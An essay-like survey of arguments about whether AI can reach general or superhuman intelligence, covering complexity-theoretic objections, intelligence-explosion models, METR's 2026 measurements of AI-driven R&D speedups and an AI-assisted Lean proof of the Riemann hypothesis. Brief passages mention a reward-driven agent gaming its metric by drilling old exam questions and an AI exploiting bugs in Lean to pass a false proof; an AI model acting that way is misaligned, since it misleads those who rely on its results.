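Some objections are meant to apply to every learning algorithm, however it is trained. The oldest comes from the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Suppose we record whether each of ten days is sunny or rainy. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. Two of them begin with nine sunny days, one ending in sun and the other in rain. If all 1,024 records are equally likely, a forecaster who predicts sun after nine sunny days will be right half the time, and so will one who predicts rain. The same holds after any other nine days, so there can't be a master algorithm for all possible worlds.

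Domingos replied, much as Legg and Hutter did, that only the world we live in matters, and it has regularities. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 dots, and nearly all look like television static. Photographs of cats, shoes and handwriting make up a tiny fraction of them and share features such as edges and continuous surfaces. A learner that relies on such features will do badly on static, but this doesn't matter because nobody needs to classify static. Zhang's 2017 experiment, in which networks generalized from genuine labels but not from random ones, fits this reply.

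The theorems do leave a serious question about whether a single method can excel at everything. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well, and the bias that suits language might not suit physics. So far, transformers have learned language, pictures, computer code and board games with fairly small changes to the design. With the planetary orbits, however, a poor choice of input format kept the network from learning distances properly.

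### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present what they regard as a proof that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation, so their claim is only about whether engineers could find the right program.

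They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she has time for of how people behave in various situations, without any errors in the data, and she may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

$$P(A(s) \in B_s) \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

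Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> contains those that a person might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a margin ε, which may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too quickly. Her method doesn't have to work every time. van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows extremely quickly with *n*. If each extra bit doubled the work, a situation of 60 bits would take about a billion billion steps.

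The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard:

1. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. We have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, on standard assumptions.
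2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. We run the method several times, test the resulting programs on new strings, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, we know that the perfect program exists. If it doesn't, we conclude that there is none.
5. We have now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method.

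Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the strings can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour may still fail on a source designed to defeat it. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but not that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

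Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning that we know is possible. Each step works equally well with "the right labels for the photographs in the ImageNet collection" in place of "human behaviour", yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour must include unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people do carry out arbitrary algorithms. Learning also becomes easier if the data include what they write down along the way. If the data leave it out, the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, and nobody would call a machine unintelligent for failing at that. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour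 is learnable.

The theorem's low standard creates another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues, who conclude that existing systems fail to meet it. Suppose that 100 of a language model's 50,000 tokens would be a natural next word in some sentence. A random choice would then be natural 0.2% of the time, and current models choose a natural word nearly every time. Success with situations of one size doesn't refute intractability, which is about how the work grows as situations get larger. But for the same reason, the theorem alone can't show that the situations people actually face are too complex.

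Even a repaired proof would apply only to human-like behaviour. A machine could surpass us at mathematics or engineering without resembling us, just as chess programs surpass us at chess without resembling us. But it would need to predict people fairly well to surpass us in diplomacy.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that no future method will help, because of the limits of mathematics. They made the case in a 2022 book and defend it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially, and since computers can only run mathematical models, no computer will reproduce what the system does.

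Landgrebe and Smith's core argument is that human life is non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages over one history needn't match averages over many. They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, £100 becomes £105 after one round and £110.25 after two. But a player who wins once and loses once has £90, and nearly everyone who keeps playing ends up with almost nothing. Similarly, they argue, data about how people have behaved are a poor guide to what comes next. A network's low error on its test set is good evidence of how it will perform only if future cases come from the same source as the training data, and in human affairs the source keeps changing.

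Landgrebe and Smith are right that a good test score guarantees nothing once conditions change. But a system can still succeed without a guarantee, and people have no guarantee either. The gamble is also easy to analyze mathematically, as their own calculation shows. They reply that it is a simple example and that real complex systems are not like it, but then the example can't support the argument.

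Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that they have shown at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics. He notes that they come close to defining complex systems as those nobody can model well enough to predict, which would make their premise true by definition. He also asks why a machine would need a perfect model. A self-driving car only has to have fewer serious accidents than we do, not be mathematically certain to avoid every accident.

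In Rapaport's reconstruction, the argument also assumes that the only way to build human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. Doing so particle by particle would indeed be hopeless because, as Landgrebe and Smith point out, one would need the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles. But developers of language models don't try to emulate anyone's brain, and brains evolved without a model of them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model and so has the same limits. It is a model, but it only has to be good enough to act on, which is a much lower standard than predicting everything a brain will do. They accept that the brain is a purely physical system and that it copes with new situations without preparation, so they would need to explain why no other physical system, including a computer, could cope about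 as well.

Landgrebe and Smith make one prediction that we can check: machines won't be able to deal with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. The new proofs of 2026 count strongly against this, and so do the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are designed to be unfamiliar. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics and games have fixed rules and life doesn't, and that narrower claim hasn't been refuted. They are also right to distrust many test scores. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on a popular programming test after finding serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited problems and signs that models had been trained on some of the solutions. But as Landgrebe and Smith say themselves, a faulty test doesn't show that the ability is absent.

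### Running out of text

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that developers had used most of the high-quality human data, or soon would. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, roughly eighteen times what the K2 Team used for its largest model.

In Hoffmann's formula, the term for limited text falls to 0.036 with 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla. So if the formula still holds at that scale, a model that had used all the available text would be quite close to the best possible prediction of text. The more serious limit is that predicting human text isn't the goal. Developers have also found partial substitutes for human text, such as text written by other models and a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning. The successes in mathematics make a shortage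 of text seem much less likely to stop progress.

### Tasks without a checker

The results of 2026 have done less to address the objection that many important tasks cannot be checked automatically. It takes years to find out whether a peace treaty will last, for example, and nobody can rerun those years to see how a different treaty would have worked.

Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of signals that could serve as rewards, including profits, exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. They suggest that a second network could combine these signals to match what a user wants and adjust the mix when the user is dissatisfied. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, the agent might track their sleep, steps and pulse.

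But many of these signals are slow, noisy or open to abuse. A science agent rewarded according to the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere may wait years for a measurable change and then have no way to tell whether its own actions were the cause. A teaching agent rewarded for exam results may learn to drill students in old exam questions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Human students and companies have the same problem and still learn a good deal from imperfect feedback, so this doesn't prove that machines can't. It does suggest that progress will be slower and less even in fields with signals like these.

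Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other tasks. A model that has learned to look for errors in its proofs might look for errors in a legal argument. If such skills carry over widely, the lack of a checker in other fields matters much less. Otherwise, AI could become far better than us at mathematics and programming but remain ordinary at politics, and so not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

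### What researchers expected

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in a report on the future of the field. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence.

This view doesn't rule out machines eventually getting there. Katja Grace and colleagues had earlier surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, in 2023, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Many researchers evidently expected new methods to achieve what scaling up existing ones couldn't.

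The AAAI survey is already dated because it preceded most of the results from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. No later survey of similar size seems to have repeated the question. Repeating it would be hard because "current approaches" now means something different. A respondent in early 2025 may have been thinking mainly of bigger models and more text, whereas the leading systems of 2026 also learn from extensive trial and error and work with tools for hours at a time. If such systems reach general intelligence, the sceptics of 2025 could say they were right about scaling alone, and their opponents could say that learning from experience was a general method all along.

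## The argument that AI will improve itself

In the argument from scale, people improve AI by buying computers, collecting data and thinking of better methods. If machines took over that work, progress would no longer depend on how fast people can think, and might speed up a great deal. This was speculation until 2026, when researchers began to measure how much AI speeds up its own development.

### Good and Chalmers

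I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

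The argument starts with a more capable machine than necessary, because one that was good only at AI research could begin the process. It also leaves open how fast and how large the improvements would be. A machine may be able to design a better successor but take a century to do it, or the successor may be only slightly better.

Chalmers's 2010 version makes it easier to see where the gap is:

1. There will be AI of human-level intelligence.
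2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any human being.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human being, there will be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence.

He thought the first step might take centuries, the second decades and the third only years. The premises and the conclusion all include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create more intelligent machines. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). If every company stopped permanently, superintelligence would never arrive, but the argument wouldn't be refuted, because the stop would be a defeater.

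The evolutionary argument supports premises 1 and 2. Chalmers argues for premise 3 separately, by describing a chain of machines. In his argument, people build a machine slightly more intelligent than they are. Because it is better at designing machines than they were, it can build one that exceeds its own intelligence by at least as much. The next machine does the same, and after enough steps there is a superintelligence.

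### The proportionality thesis

The chain depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose we could measure intelligence on a numerical scale, and each machine scored 10% higher than its designer. The fiftieth machine would score 117 times as high as the people who started the chain. If each gain were instead half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), no machine would ever score more than about 21% above those people. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so Good's observation is consistent with both.

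Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He wrote that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents a computer or nothing important. But this is a single example from the beginning of a field, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries.

The thesis also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and Chollet denies that there is a single quantity to measure. Chalmers partly avoids this problem by restating the argument for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as skill at AI research. He then has to link that ability to the others we care about. A machine might get better at training networks but remain a poor diplomat. It would have to use its skill to build a good diplomat, and if diplomacy can only be learned from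 years of real negotiations, better training methods might help only a little.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect self-improving machines to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. For that to happen, growth would have to stay fast through many doublings. He considers this such a strong claim that its defenders bear the burden of proof.

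One of his reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. He cites work on computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each improvement in AI may likewise take more work than the last.

Another objection is that a process with several steps can go only as fast as its slowest step allows. Computer scientists know a version of this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for thinking and programming and one for waiting for a computer to finish. If AI does the nine weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks, which is only about five times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the project would still take a week. *AI 2027 is a Bet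 Against Amdahl's Law* applies this objection to a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project. The group estimated how long each milestone would take without help from AI and then how much AI would speed up the work, but AI may not speed up the slowest parts.

Thorstad also points out that fast growth may not last. Transistors can't shrink below the size of an atom, and bigger computers need more electricity. Better inputs may also bring smaller and smaller gains in performance. Chess programs have gained rating points at a fairly steady rate while the computing power behind them multiplied. Under the scaling law for language models, a hundred times the computation likewise removes only about half of the avoidable loss.

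These are good reasons not to take the proportionality thesis for granted, but they don't refute it. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough. In the past, that effort grew only as fast as universities and companies could hire people. If software can do the research, anyone with enough computers can add researchers by copying the software.

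### A single mind and a civilization

Chollet raised a different objection in a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. He thinks the argument overrates what a single mind can do. A person with Einstein's brain who lived 20,000 years ago wouldn't have discovered relativity, because the necessary mathematics, measurements and colleagues didn't exist. On Chollet's view, most human intelligence is in our books, tools and institutions. Billions of people have lived, and none has designed a mind greater than their own by working alone. He argues that if anything does, it will be a civilization. Civilization already improves itself, because scientists use the results of science to do more science. He thinks this loop has produced roughly steady progress even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

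Chollet's argument is strong against the idea of a single isolated program that rewrites itself until it can take over the world, but weaker against what the AI companies are doing. A language model starts with much of what civilization has written down, and its developers can run thousands of copies that use the same tools, databases and computers as their human staff. That looks more like suddenly adding many members to a civilization than like creating a lone genius.

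His claim that progress has been steady also depends on how we measure it. Progress was exponential for decades if we count transistors on a chip, but it may look flat or declining if we ask physicists how important each decade's discoveries were. Sciences that depend on clinical trials or new telescopes are hard to speed up. AI research is easier to speed up than most sciences because its experiments run on computers, though computers are expensive and experiments with large models can take weeks.

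### A model of returns to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson offer a simple quantitative model of whether faster research effort can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how AI might change the world. The model covers only software and holds the number of chips fixed. It doesn't need to measure intelligence, because software quality can mean efficiency. If quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability.

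Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where cumulative effort is all the work that anyone has ever put into the field. To double the quality once, researchers have to multiply the cumulative effort by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. The next doubling requires them to multiply a larger total by the same factor, so it takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new work. But if AI does all the research, the improved software now supplies work at twice the rate. Each doubling therefore takes

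$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take this long:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| *r* = 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. The times 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + … add up to about 3.4 years, so software quality in the model becomes infinite within that time. A given set of chips must have some limit to what it can do, and the model applies only while that limit is far off. If *r* is 0.5, software keeps improving forever but ever more slowly. The boundary between these two cases is *r* = 1, the model's counterpart to the proportionality thesis.

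Bloom's figures for chips show that ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays above 1. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If cumulative effort grew by about the same factor, *r* was around 5. Each doubling took more work than the one before, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips had supplied the researchers. To rule out an explosion in AI software, Thorstad would have to show that *r* is below 1 for software, not just that ideas get harder to find.

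The estimates for software are closer to the border. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI put *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Forethought concludes from the available evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Its follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a central estimate for *r* of about 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the probability that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the probability that it would compress more than ten years into less than one at about 20%. These figures apply only if AI has taken over the research completely.

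The exact value of *r* deserves little weight because AI companies rarely publish how much research they do, which makes cumulative effort hard to measure. *r* could also fall as researchers use up the best ideas, in which case an explosion would begin but not last.

### When chips are scarce

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed. Software progress might instead follow a formula that Tadepalli (2026) takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

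$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

If R&D compute, the computing power that runs experiments, stays the same while labour doubles, progress speeds up by a factor of only 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 0.55</sup> times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.2, this factor is about 1.22, so progress slows down. An explosion would require an *r* above 1.8.

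However, better software can also save computing power. If a new method trains the same model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. In that case, both factors in the formula double and the first version of the model holds. But the savings disappear if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments on the largest models and those models keep growing.

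The data don't settle this. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion requires that labour can substitute well enough for computing power and that new ideas don't run out too fast. The paper uses data from four AI companies over about ten years. In its basic model, labour could replace computing power fairly easily. When the model accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, the two became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, considers limits on data, computing power and experiments in a July note on the economics of self-improvement. It finds none of the evidence for these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It says the most uncertain quantity is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models become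 more capable.

### What people measured in 2026

One can try to measure AI's effect on a single task, a researcher's whole output, or the progress of a company's models. The results differ enormously, partly because these are different quantities.

In early 2025, METR had experienced programmers do single tasks on their own software projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that a repeat of the experiment gave some evidence of a speedup. It called the data very weak because cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour had affected who took part, and because it couldn't time people reliably when they used several AI agents at once. The 2025 figure is out of date as a measure of AI, but the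 programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, because it thought the survey had too few respondents and questions too coarse to show much about risk.

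Gains in speed can also overstate gains in value. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey published in May, because people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Someone who makes twenty charts in the time one used to take isn't twenty times as useful. A similar objection applies to measuring a company's progress by how much code it writes. In the discussion of Thomas Kwa's post on Anthropic's code output, one participant suggested that teams can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

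From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records and staffing data, and interview about 15 employees, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

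The public part of METR's evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. But a point on the index has no fixed meaning, and that figure depends on assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative.

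The index measures performance on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so it leaves out the same kinds of work as the training methods do. METR acknowledged that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. It also noted that an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

Anthropic's own estimates are similar. In the public version of its August risk report, as Brinsa recounts, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2, and the nonprofit METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites estimates of at least 1.5 from the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from its documentation for a Haiku model. Anthropic's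 safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

Other developers have published fewer comparable figures. The 1% that AlphaEvolve saved in training Google's Gemini models came from a single improvement, whereas the figures for Anthropic are meant to cover everything the company does.

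### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

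New methods can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. People invented that method, so acceleration alone isn't a sign that AI is improving itself.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning is roughly that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments.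 If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, it has to go up by a factor of 3², or 9. Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9 for this stage. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10.

She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. The factor of ten is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement may be a coincidence.

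Tadepalli questions the assumption that only labour has increased. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computers for their experiments. This compute is separate from training compute, which METR ruled out. If labour and R&D compute have both tripled, then by Greenblatt's formula software progress has tripled too. The extra labour alone would have multiplied it by 1.83, which is about two-fifths of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. He infers the extra computing power from the company's incentives, so his conclusion depends on that inference. AI could also be credited with part of the rest if Anthropic bought the computers because AI had made them more useful.

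Software that improves itself can keep improving on the chips it already has, but a process that needs three times as many computers for each step will soon run into the limits of money, factories and electricity.

### A burst or an explosion

A doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Suppose a field has accumulated one unit of research effort, and its researchers add 0.3 units a year. Then AI makes them ten times as productive and stops improving. They now add 3 units a year, so the total goes from 1 to 4, then to 7, then to 10. That is two doublings in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 0.5 in the third. At first this looks just like the start of an explosion. To sustain two doublings a year, AI has to keep making researchers more productive.

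There are some signs that AI is improving itself. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The main gap is in autonomy. Chan and Huamani report that METR understood AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon. For now, people choose most of the directions, and in Eth and Davidson's model the feedback loop is complete only when AI does all the work.

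Choosing research directions may be the hardest part of AI research to hand over to AI. An AI agent can learn to program an experiment from tests that pass or fail, but it takes months to find out whether an experiment was worth running. Researchers call good judgment about which experiments to run "research taste," and most of the forecasts depend on how fast AI acquires it.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define such a researcher as AI so good that a company would choose it without any human researchers over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually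 all tasks before 2028.

That percentage is a judgment, not a measurement or the output of a single formula. It also concerns a lower standard than superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as greatly exceeding humans. But if the forecasters are right about both milestones, machines that met the lower standard would be working on the next generation of machines.

The forecast starts from METR's estimates. Lifland and colleagues take the doubled pace and the 80% share and conclude that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They then use several methods to work out when AI will replace researchers:

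- The recent trend in research taste, extended in a straight line, gives late 2027 at the latest.
- An extrapolation of how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work gives mid-2028.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated point to late 2027.
- The group's own detailed model gives February 2027, if one keeps only the runs that match a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026. Adding the condition that the speedup was 1.2 in May makes the date later.

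The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Nearly all use data from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate or on what employees say about themselves. If the true speedup were 1.3, which METR wouldn't have found surprising, AI's part in it would be only about 1.2, and the forecasters would have had far less reason to change their minds.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the boldest version of their detailed model then gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. They say that the model went wrong and that they don't yet know why. Keeping only its most extreme runs is a reasonable stopgap, but they didn't design the model to be accurate in those runs.

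They had also shortened their forecasts earlier in the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks the signs were visible long before METR's report. Forecasters who keep shortening their timelines have probably been too cautious, though their next revision could still lengthen them.

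In May, before METR's assessment, Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was a more than 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has seen more of the evidence than most people but also has a stake in the outcome. His forecast doesn't cover how fast the research would then go. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts couldn't agree on how likely such scenarios were.

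Cotra calculates that superintelligence is less than a year away if the acceleration simply compounds, which she calls the naive extrapolation. It assumes that the speedup is real, that AI caused most of it, that *r* is high enough, that chips don't run short and that skill at graded tasks carries over to research taste. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would be true about 17% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a fast-improving AI could help with several of them at once, and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project evidently consider them more likely than that. Some of the five should become easier to judge during 2027. If Anthropic's index slows down again while its researchers keep getting faster tools, the doubling was temporary.

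## Whether superhuman results require comprehension

A forecast of when AI will outdo human researchers does not settle whether the AI will comprehend its own research. There are two opposing views of how superintelligence and comprehension are connected.

On the structure view, a superintelligent machine would have to comprehend a great deal. It would meet cases that nobody had met before, and McDermott's estimate of the size of Block's table suggests that no stored list of answers could cover them all. To succeed, the machine would have to grasp the structure behind the cases. Good's guess that understanding evolved for the sake of economy fits this view, and so do the theorems that sufficiently capable agents must have world models.

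On the search view, a machine can get superhuman results without comprehending them if it can produce enough candidates and check each one. A burglar who tries every combination on a safe will open it without knowing how the lock works, because the door opens when he has the right one. This approach works only where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

Mathematics suits the search view better than any other field, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof mechanically. But even in mathematics, blind search is impractical for long proofs. If a proof has 50 steps, with 20 plausible moves at each, there are 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, sequences to try. Lean can reject invalid steps, but it doesn't show which valid ones lead towards the theorem. A guesser that picks the right move 90% of the time will get all 50 right about once in 194 attempts. The search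 therefore needs very good guesses, and the two views differ over whether anything could make such guesses about a new problem without understanding some of the mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, AI produced several proofs that bear on this question.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the simplest version, that primes are spread out much as if each whole number *x* had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime. Up to a billion, this rule predicts about 1,700 too many primes, out of nearly 51 million. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count to, which for a billion is about 31,600.

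On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis after months of work with an unreleased version of Claude. In his account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right setting for the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof repeatedly applies a theta lift, a construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* of these lifts to control a sum over primes up to *X*, so a sum up to a million takes about a thousand lifts.

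Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge later called his claim of more than 250,000 pages a joke.

People have misunderstood one another when arguing about this proof because it raises three separate questions: whether the theorem is true, whether people comprehend the proof, and whether the model comprehended it.

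### Whether the theorem is true

The theorem is true. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four things to check in any AI-generated proof in Lean. Someone must have translated the theorem correctly into Lean's language, Lean must accept the code without errors, the code must prove that exact theorem instead of a slightly altered one, and it mustn't succeed only because of a bug in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the day after the announcement that the proof passes all four checks. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

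Aaronson points out that errors in Lean's core have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such an error. He still bet that the proof would stand, because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate. The communities then ran several independently written checkers on the proof, two of which have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. One of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), while a person reading one line of the code every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years.

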